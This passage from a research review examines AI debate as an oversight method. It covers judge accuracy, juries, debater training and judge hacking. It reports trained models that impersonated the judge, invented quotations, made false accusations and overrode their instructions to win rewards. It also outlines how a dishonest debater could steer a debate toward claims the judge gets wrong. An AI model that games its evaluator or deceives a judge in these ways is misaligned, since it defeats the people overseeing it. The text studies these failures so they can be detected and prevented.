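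Their knowledge also distorts the comparison with people. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 of its 28 mistakes (18%) and abandoned 17 of its 162 right answers (10%). The 324 people corrected 35% of their mistakes but abandoned 16% of their right answers. By the formula above, a judge that started at 85% and switched at the people's rates would lose about 8 points, more than Claude lost. A judge that started where the people did and switched at Claude's rates would gain about 4 points. The switching rates would probably change with the starting point, because the few questions a strong judge gets wrong tend to be hard. Still, much of the difference between people and Claude may come from how much each already knew.

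### Giving a model a false belief

To create room for improvement, Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold a correct or an incorrect belief about the general topic. This lowered the judges' accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Debate significantly raised accuracy for both Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%, and GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed.

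The averages combine opposite changes. After a debate, Claude judges with a correct belief went from 91.4% to 93.4%, while those with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy lowered the first group from 92% to 75% and raised the second from 11% to 21%. This may be because a judge tends to follow a lone advocate, but can always find arguments for what it already believes when it hears two.

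However, a model told to hold a belief may only be role-playing. The judge was instructed to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have failed to recognize the better argument, or may have recognized it and stayed in character. The results without an assigned belief are therefore better evidence about model judges, even though they leave less room for improvement.

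### Votes and juries

The researchers also tested whether several judges do better than one. They grouped existing human verdicts into 72 panels, each made up of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

The majority vote was right about as often as expected if the three judges on each panel were independent. In the three conditions that supplied the panels, 58.6% of individual verdicts after the debate were right, which would produce a correct majority 63% of the time. Confidence weighting was the best protocol in the study, but it beat the plain majority by only two panels out of 72.

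Discussion did not reliably improve people's accuracy. In one condition, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within what chance could produce. Confidence rose by about 5 points in both conditions.

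Majority voting raised the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 50.5% to 53.8%, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three. These figures are limited evidence about voting, because the researchers gave most members of half the panels the correct belief and most members of the other half the false one. If every judge had kept its belief, the majority would have been right in exactly half the panels, whatever their size. A panel whose members make their own mistakes might do better or worse.

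The deliberation results are more informative because they show how judges influence one another. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, accuracy on panels with a correct majority fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Without that requirement, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from five models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't improve panels of seven copies of Claude, which went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges on the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped.

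Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive among identical judges, but their evidence is weak. In panels of three copies, minority judges gave in more often when their belief was correct than when it was false, though the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for confidence (p = .22). The instructions may also have made the false belief harder to give up.

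### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, whose hidden tests show whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and the only information withheld from it was whether the solution was correct.

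Unlike in the debates described so far, one model, the proposer, solves the problem itself and argues for its solution. A second model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then give speeches, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy for each pairing. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

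| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Those judges also checked less when a critic was present. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the consultancy transcripts but only 16% to 31% of the debates. In the three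 successful pairings, the judges checked at least 78% of the time in every format.

This explanation rests on only five pairings, and the researchers acknowledge that it is a hypothesis. Both conditions held in the three successes and both failed in the two failures, so the data can't show which matters more. A further test supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B and kept the transcripts, the score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score after debate barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. The gain from debate shrank to 3.3 points because the larger judge did better without debate.

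The gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to verify the solution step by step. When the researchers removed these instructions, the smaller judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate on that pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The 14.0-point gain was therefore partly due to the original prompt making the judge do worse in consultancy.

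A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as one that read the whole debate, so the later speeches had no measurable benefit. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help either. On these tasks, one independent check provides most of the full procedure's benefit with fewer speeches.

### A measure that can flatter debate

Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for solutions that are correct and one for those that are not. The F1 score for each class is

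2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For the correct class, a hit is a correct solution the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong solution it accepts, and a miss is a correct solution it rejects. The researchers chose this measure because consultancy inclines judges to accept whatever the proposer offers, and a judge that does so scores well on plain accuracy when most solutions are correct.

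Macro-F1 has the opposite weakness. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything without reading it has an F1 of 82 on the correct solutions and 0 on the incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 41. A judge that flips a coin can expect F1 scores of about 58 and 38, for a macro-F1 of 48, but its expected accuracy is only 50%, compared with 70% for the judge that accepts everything. If consultancy makes a judge accept nearly everything and debate merely makes it reject more, macro-F1 can be higher under debate even though the judge is no better at spotting errors.

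In the three pairings where macro-F1 rose, the judge became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, rather than merely stricter. A judge that was merely stricter would reject more of both, but here the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions widened. With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, adding the critic's opening to the bare solution cut acceptance of wrong solutions by 35.0 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 1.8, widening the gap by 36.8 points. The gap widened by 32.8 points with the Gemini judge and 24.8 with the Claude judge. In the two pairings where macro-F1 did not rise, the gap changed by −3.6 and 4.0 points.

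The size of the gain still depends on the measure. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the programming problems. If the same share of its proposed solutions was correct, the changes in acceptance amount to a gain in accuracy of about 10.5 points. Macro-F1 rose by 18.5 points.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Carro and colleagues compared each judge with its own earlier answer, while Elasky and colleagues mainly compared debate with consultancy. This difference in baselines explains little. In the second study, the condition closest to a pre-debate judgment shows the judge only the solution. The Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 66.1 in that condition, far below its 83.3 after a debate. Macro-F1 exaggerates such gains, but the acceptance rates show that it does not create them.

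A more important difference is the critic's freedom to agree. A capable critic that endorses a solution gives the judge a reason to accept it, even if the judge ignores every argument. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's, as it would if the judge had mostly adopted the critic's opinion. With assigned sides, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues and the running example, the debaters' positions give the judge no such help. An experimenter could measure this effect by showing some judges only the critic's vote and others its arguments as well.

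The tasks also differ in what a judge can check. If a critic gives an input that makes a program fail, the judge can trace the program and confirm the failure. If a debater claims that a reactor never produced plasma, a judge who has never heard of the reactor can't confirm the claim and can only weigh one assertion against another. In both tasks, opponents can expose contradictions and implausible details.

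Neither study gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, but the human judges in the first study were at a similar disadvantage. They knew little about the topics, while Claude Opus 4.5 had been trained on text about them, so the debates gave these judges new facts. The model judges had probably been trained on much of the same material. This may be why the debates helped people but not most models, and this explanation agrees with the results of Khan and colleagues.

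Debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the critic but not very weak. A very weak judge, such as Gemma-3-4B, can't follow or check the arguments, and a judge as good as the critic has little to learn from it. But ability alone doesn't predict the result, since GPT-5.2 gained from debate although it was already strong. Before relying on a judge, it is sensible to test it with and without a debate on the kind of questions it will decide.

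The programming and puzzle results are encouraging, but they don't transfer directly to the running example. In the example, debaters are assigned their sides, so judge C can't rely on a critic's endorsement. Elasky and colleagues also tested only judges from the same family as the debaters. A judge from family C might notice errors that A and B share, or it might follow their reasoning less well.

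### Arguments written to exploit a judge's biases

In all these experiments, the debaters tried to be convincing by ordinary means. Liu and colleagues, whose detective debates showed a possible effect of speaking order, mainly wanted to know whether rhetorical tricks would change people's verdicts. They wrote a plain debate for each of four stories and then 64 altered versions, in which one side used one of four techniques:

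- anchoring, which gives early information more influence by changing where it reappears in the argument
- fallacies, such as misrepresenting the other side's position
- jargon, meaning technical or legal language that adds no evidence
- verbosity, or a longer case.

Each technique appeared equally often on the side accusing the real culprit and on the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the experiment could separate the technique's effect on the judge from the effect of being on the correct side.

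Across all four techniques, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side that used one (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise persuade half the readers would persuade about 59%. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so some readers may have responded to that rather than to the length.

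The size of the effect is hard to generalise. The researchers rewrote each altered debate until at least one of six model judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, so they tested only tricks that had already worked on a model. Like the evidence on speaking order, the result comes from only four stories.

A more serious problem is that the opponent could not answer the tricks. When the researchers altered one side's speeches, they kept the other side's speeches from the plain debate. Debate relies on the opponent to expose tricks, but here the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The experiment supports the conclusion that presentation influences people when nobody draws their attention to it, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title that cognitive biases compromise AI safety via debate.

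Judges may be less likely to be misled if they notice the manipulation. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants identified the manipulated side after giving their verdicts, and people who have already rejected a side may be quicker to call it biased. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other participants who explained their verdicts. This is also only an association, but an inexpensive experiment could test whether this focus helps by asking some judges to list the physical evidence before they decide.

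If both debaters use such techniques equally well, the effects may cancel out. The techniques lower accuracy when the side defending the false answer uses them more, as it might if it has less evidence. The debaters in this experiment used them because the researchers told them to. The section "What changes when debaters are trained to win" discusses whether debaters learn judge hacking on their own.

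### Questions with no agreed answer

All these measurements need an answer key, and many of the questions people want help with have none. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree. Some ask for a moral judgment, such as whether doctors should sacrifice one patient's mobility to save that of four others. Others concern taste, customs, politics or unsolved problems in science. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which at most 70% agreed.

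One study compared how often five models stayed neutral in different roles. A model could answer a question itself, compare two prepared answers, score each answer separately, or judge a three-round debate between two copies of itself. The prompts always allowed a neutral answer or a tie. The models were generally most neutral when answering directly, especially on controversial questions and matters of taste. They usually picked a side more often when judging a debate on the same questions, but debate led to more ties in some cases, such as Llama 3.1 8B on social and cultural norms.

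A judge can reasonably pick a winner even if it treats the question as open, because the instructions asked it to compare the cases and one side's may be better argued. It would be a mistake to treat that verdict as an answer to the question. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may declare ties more or less often.

The researchers then swapped the debaters and found that the share of ties depended mainly on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters. They conclude that judges keep their initial stance whatever the debaters say. The tie rate can't establish this, because a judge could declare a tie in 30% of debates whoever is debating and still pick different winners in the rest. Testing the conclusion would require checking whether the same side keeps winning when a stronger debater takes over the opposing case.

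When a question has no agreed answer, the accuracy of a verdict on it may be either unknown or undefined. Whether parallel universes exist presumably has a true answer, so a verdict's accuracy is unknown but could in principle be checked one day. Accuracy is undefined for a question such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, because no answer holds for everyone. In both cases, an experimenter can currently observe only which side persuaded the judge. If models A and B argue each side equally often, A's win rate measures how persuasive A is to that judge. A side that wins whichever model defends it may be easier to argue or closer to the judge's own opinion.

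## What changes when debaters are trained to win

The debaters in the previous sections tried to win, but they were not trained on the verdicts. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to train models, with the verdict as the reward. Training changes what the debaters write, so a judge that is reliable at the start may not stay reliable.

### From verdict to reward

In the running example, A and B debate a question and judge C reads the transcript. If C picks A's side, A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. A learning algorithm then adjusts each debater's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. This makes speeches like the winning ones more likely and speeches like the losing ones less likely. The debaters then debate new questions, and the cycle repeats. C's weights normally stay frozen, so C doesn't learn from its mistakes.

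Researchers usually train debaters by self-play, in which one model argues both sides and learns from both. They also tend to replace the single verdict with a more graded reward, such as the judge's confidence in a debater's side or the share of several verdicts that side wins.

The reward depends on the text that C reads, not on the debaters' names, so A can drift towards whatever wording C favours without any information about which model is judging or whether it has a preference. Blinding C stops it from rewarding A's reputation but not A's style. Training also weakens the protection offered by a judge from a third model family. C may not favour A or B at first, but both will learn to produce what it prefers, perhaps at different speeds.

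### Why training magnifies a small, steady error

Suppose C is more likely to pick a debater that uses some empty phrase, so that using it raises the debater's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. That is about the size of the possible style preference in "Choosing a judge from a third model family". An untrained debater uses the phrase in 1% of its debates. Against an opponent that never uses it, the phrase adds 0.04 percentage points to the debater's win rate, which is too small for any evaluation to detect.

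Under a simple learning rule, each update multiplies the odds that the debater uses the phrase by

*e*^(*ηd*),

where *d* is the phrase's effect on the chance of winning, here 0.04, and *η* sets the speed of learning. With *η* = 1, 100 updates multiply the odds by about 55, and the debater uses the phrase in 36% of its debates. After 200 updates the figure is 97%, and the phrase adds 3.9 points to the win rate. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they push in the same direction.

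A random error has no such effect. If C favours the phrase in one debate and penalises it in the next, *d* averages zero and the odds don't tend to rise. An unstable judge therefore slows learning, but a biased judge consistently rewards the wrong behaviour. People have steady biases too, such as the susceptibility to rhetorical tricks that Liu and colleagues found.

A judge can also mistakenly penalize correct work. In one transcript published by Elasky and colleagues, a judge rejected a correct program because of a bug that the preceding line of code ruled out, although both debaters had described the code correctly. If a judge made this mistake regularly, training would teach the proposer to avoid a harmless way of writing code and the critic to object to it.

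Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training. Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which fits better because training pushes debaters toward that answer. Win rates are no guide either, because once both debaters in self-play use a phrase that sways the judge in every speech, each wins half the debates again.

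### An early success with hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated questions about a story in two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. One copy defended the correct answer and the other defended a plausible wrong one.

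The model first imitated transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. It then wrote alternative speeches for the same side of the same question and learned to prefer those that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the correct answer only half the time.

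After the debaters were trained to win, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such improvement. Judge hacking is unlikely to explain the gain, because copies of one model argued both sides. A trick that worked equally well for both sides would not have raised accuracy, so training must have helped the correct side more.

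The experiment was a mild test, however. The judge did not have the story, but it was a much stronger model than the debaters, so it was probably hard to fool. Rebuttals may also have contributed little. When the judge read two consultants' speeches together, one for each answer, most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy disappeared, even though neither consultant had seen the other's arguments. And because the researchers assigned the sides, the debaters spent half of their training defending wrong answers.

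### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a judge model weaker than the debaters. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdict as the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, and judge hacking is one form of it.

The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

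In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model acted as both the proposer, who wrote the solution, and a critic, who wrote a short critique that the judge read before deciding. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward was the share of votes for its solution, and the critic's was the remainder. In both versions, the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

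Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to it. A model trained on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. As the researchers emphasise, keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the extra two points, because on a task without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

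The baseline model learned to impersonate the judge or a critic within its own solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% it did so almost always. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the proposer did not learn to impersonate either one, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

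Some of debate's benefit may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A baseline with equally slow learning would show how much the critic itself contributed.

### What the critic learned

In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

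The reward also overrode the critic's instructions. One version of the prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it quibbled over the wording of problems just as much as a critic with adversarial instructions. A critic that gets no reward for agreeing will eventually object to almost everything, so the judge learns very little from its objections. This weakens a benefit described in "Whether the judge picks the correct side", where a judge could learn a lot from whether the critic agreed.

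Training to win had a better effect on the proposer. It also overrode the researchers' instruction to give wrong answers, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. A model that had acquired a harmful aim through earlier training, rather than from instructions, might be harder to correct.

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals. Letting the proposer rebut the critic made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to the normal judge's accuracy without a rebuttal. Since both versions were debates, slower learning probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, the rebuttals were not well argued, because the proposer had also started using capitals and accusations.

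In a separate test, the researchers kept the proposer's solutions fixed and gave the critic the true verdicts as a training signal. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. It could evidently acquire the knowledge it needed, so the obstacle was getting this judge to accept it.

### Better answers from a worse judge

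At about the same time, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse because the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

Answers can improve even as the judge gets worse. Suppose a judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a hacking critic then lowers these rates to 30% and 5%. A correct solution still earns the proposer more than a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions. An acceptance is still good evidence that a solution is right, but a rejection is now weak evidence that it is wrong, because the judge rejects 70% of correct solutions as well as 95% of wrong ones.

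Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to problem difficulty. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of its problems, so they restricted its reasoning to make it weaker. This explanation is plausible because a critic that mostly reads correct solutions can rarely win with an honest objection. But the models, judges and training methods also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

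### How systematic errors let the false side win

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues summarise these conclusions. In a recursive debate, the debaters narrow a large question to one small claim for the judge to settle, as in the prime-counting example. The argument can be reconstructed from four premises:

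1. Training rewards a debater for winning, whether or not its side is true.
2. The judge reliably gets certain small claims wrong.
3. A dishonest debater can steer the debate to one of those claims.
4. The judge's ruling on that claim decides the whole debate.

If all four conditions hold, the false side can win even though the judge is right about nearly everything. The first and fourth are features of the protocol. The evidence for the second is strong, because the judges in earlier sections consistently favored certain orders, formats and lengths. The third is the least certain, because the honest debater is also trying to steer. The two mathematics experiments show that trained critics can find a judge's weaknesses, but neither used a recursive protocol.

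Part of the argument for juries is that different judges get different claims wrong, so a claim that fools one judge may not fool the majority. Suppose a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 200 small claims, and each judge is wrong on 1% of claims. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 200 produces a wrong verdict.

| Jury | Wrong on a given claim | Wrong on at least one of 200 |
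|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1% | 87% |
| Three judges with independent errors | 0.03% | 6% |
| Three judges that share half their errors | 0.5% | 64% |

The third row better matches the evidence on model judges, whose errors correlate strongly (see "How far the result depends on the run, the judge and the number of debates"). Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from panels of identical models, consistent with Voudouris and colleagues' prediction that shared biases would survive a vote. Carro's group also notes that its debaters argued fixed statements and did not search for claims that would fool the jury, so its results don't show how juries would perform under that kind of attack.

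The rule for turning the jury's votes into a reward also matters. If the reward is the share of votes, a debater who fools one judge out of three gains a third of the maximum. If the reward depends on the majority verdict, fooling one judge gains nothing unless the other two disagree. Averaging scores can be worse, because one judge's extreme score can outweigh the others. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average by any amount, and proposes a robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. This method doesn't protect against a bias that most of the judges share.

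### False cases that cost too much to refute

A false case can also win before a judge that makes no mistakes if the honest debater can't find the flaw. The 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may break an easy question into subclaims too hard for either side to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, of which exactly one is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but the rules require him to challenge a particular step. He has to guess, so he picks a true step 99 times out of 100, and Alice wins. Barnes observed this problem in 2020 in experiments that were not designed to produce it.

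*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which debater has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

In the example, Bob gives every step a probability of 99%. Alice can't identify the false step either, so any step she picks is true 99% of the time, as Bob said. On average, she gains nothing by challenging him. Bob's estimates also imply one false step on average, so they don't support Alice's conclusion.

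The researchers prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover can break the question into subclaims that it can solve and that meet a stability condition. They also prove that, even if the stability condition fails, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

An argument is stable, roughly, if small changes in its subclaims' probabilities do not overturn its conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is unstable even when every step is true. If each step's probability drops from 100% to 99%, it is possible that one step is always false, in which case the argument always fails. An argument that needs any 90 of the 100 steps is much more stable. At 99% per step, one step is false on average, so the chance that more than ten are false is at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

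The protocol therefore rejects true claims for which the prover can't find a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they correct the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability in the wrong terms.

Both guarantees assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly, so the protocol does not protect against judge hacking. The guarantees also apply to debaters who use the best available strategies, which training may not find. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used the protocol to train language models on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives, although they designed the rewards to match the theory.

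### Testing the judge before and during training

In the baseline run of the mathematics experiment, the judge's weights stayed fixed and only the solutions changed, yet its verdicts became less accurate. A test on untrained debaters therefore measures how well a judge handles those debaters' speeches, and trained debaters may write very differently.

Such a test is still worth running because it can rule a judge out. If the judge already favours longer speeches or the first speaker, training will probably teach the debaters to exploit that bias. Before using debate to supply rewards on a new kind of task, *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends also checking whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critique or simply trusts it. Passing all these checks shows only that training starts from a reasonable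 point.

During training, the most useful addition is a second judge, D, whose verdicts never affect the reward. If the trained version of A wins 75% of its debates against the untrained version when C judges, but 55% when D judges the same transcripts, much of A's apparent progress is specific to C. Either A has learned to exploit C, or D can't recognise better arguments, and testing on questions with known answers can help distinguish the two. D has to come from a different model family from C, since a judge with the same biases would be vulnerable to the same tricks. An experimenter who uses D's verdicts to decide when to stop training also needs a fresh judge for the final evaluation, because D has influenced the result.

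The experimenter should keep some questions with known answers out of training and run debates on them throughout training, ideally tracking correct and wrong answers separately. If the judge accepts wrong answers more often over time, the proposer is probably hacking it, and if it rejects correct answers more often, the critic probably is. When debaters are assigned sides, the equivalent measure is how often the correct side wins.

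The order-swap and paraphrasing tests also need repeating after training, because debaters can learn to exploit a bias that was harmless before. When the self-play win rate stays level, debates against saved earlier versions show whether each debater is still changing. Kenton and colleagues used this method and found that the proposer and critic had largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training.

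Many of the questions people want to use debate for have no answer key. For these questions, experimenters can still compare judges, ask people to read a sample of transcripts, and watch for warning signs such as longer critiques, invented quotations or increasingly short explanations from the judge.
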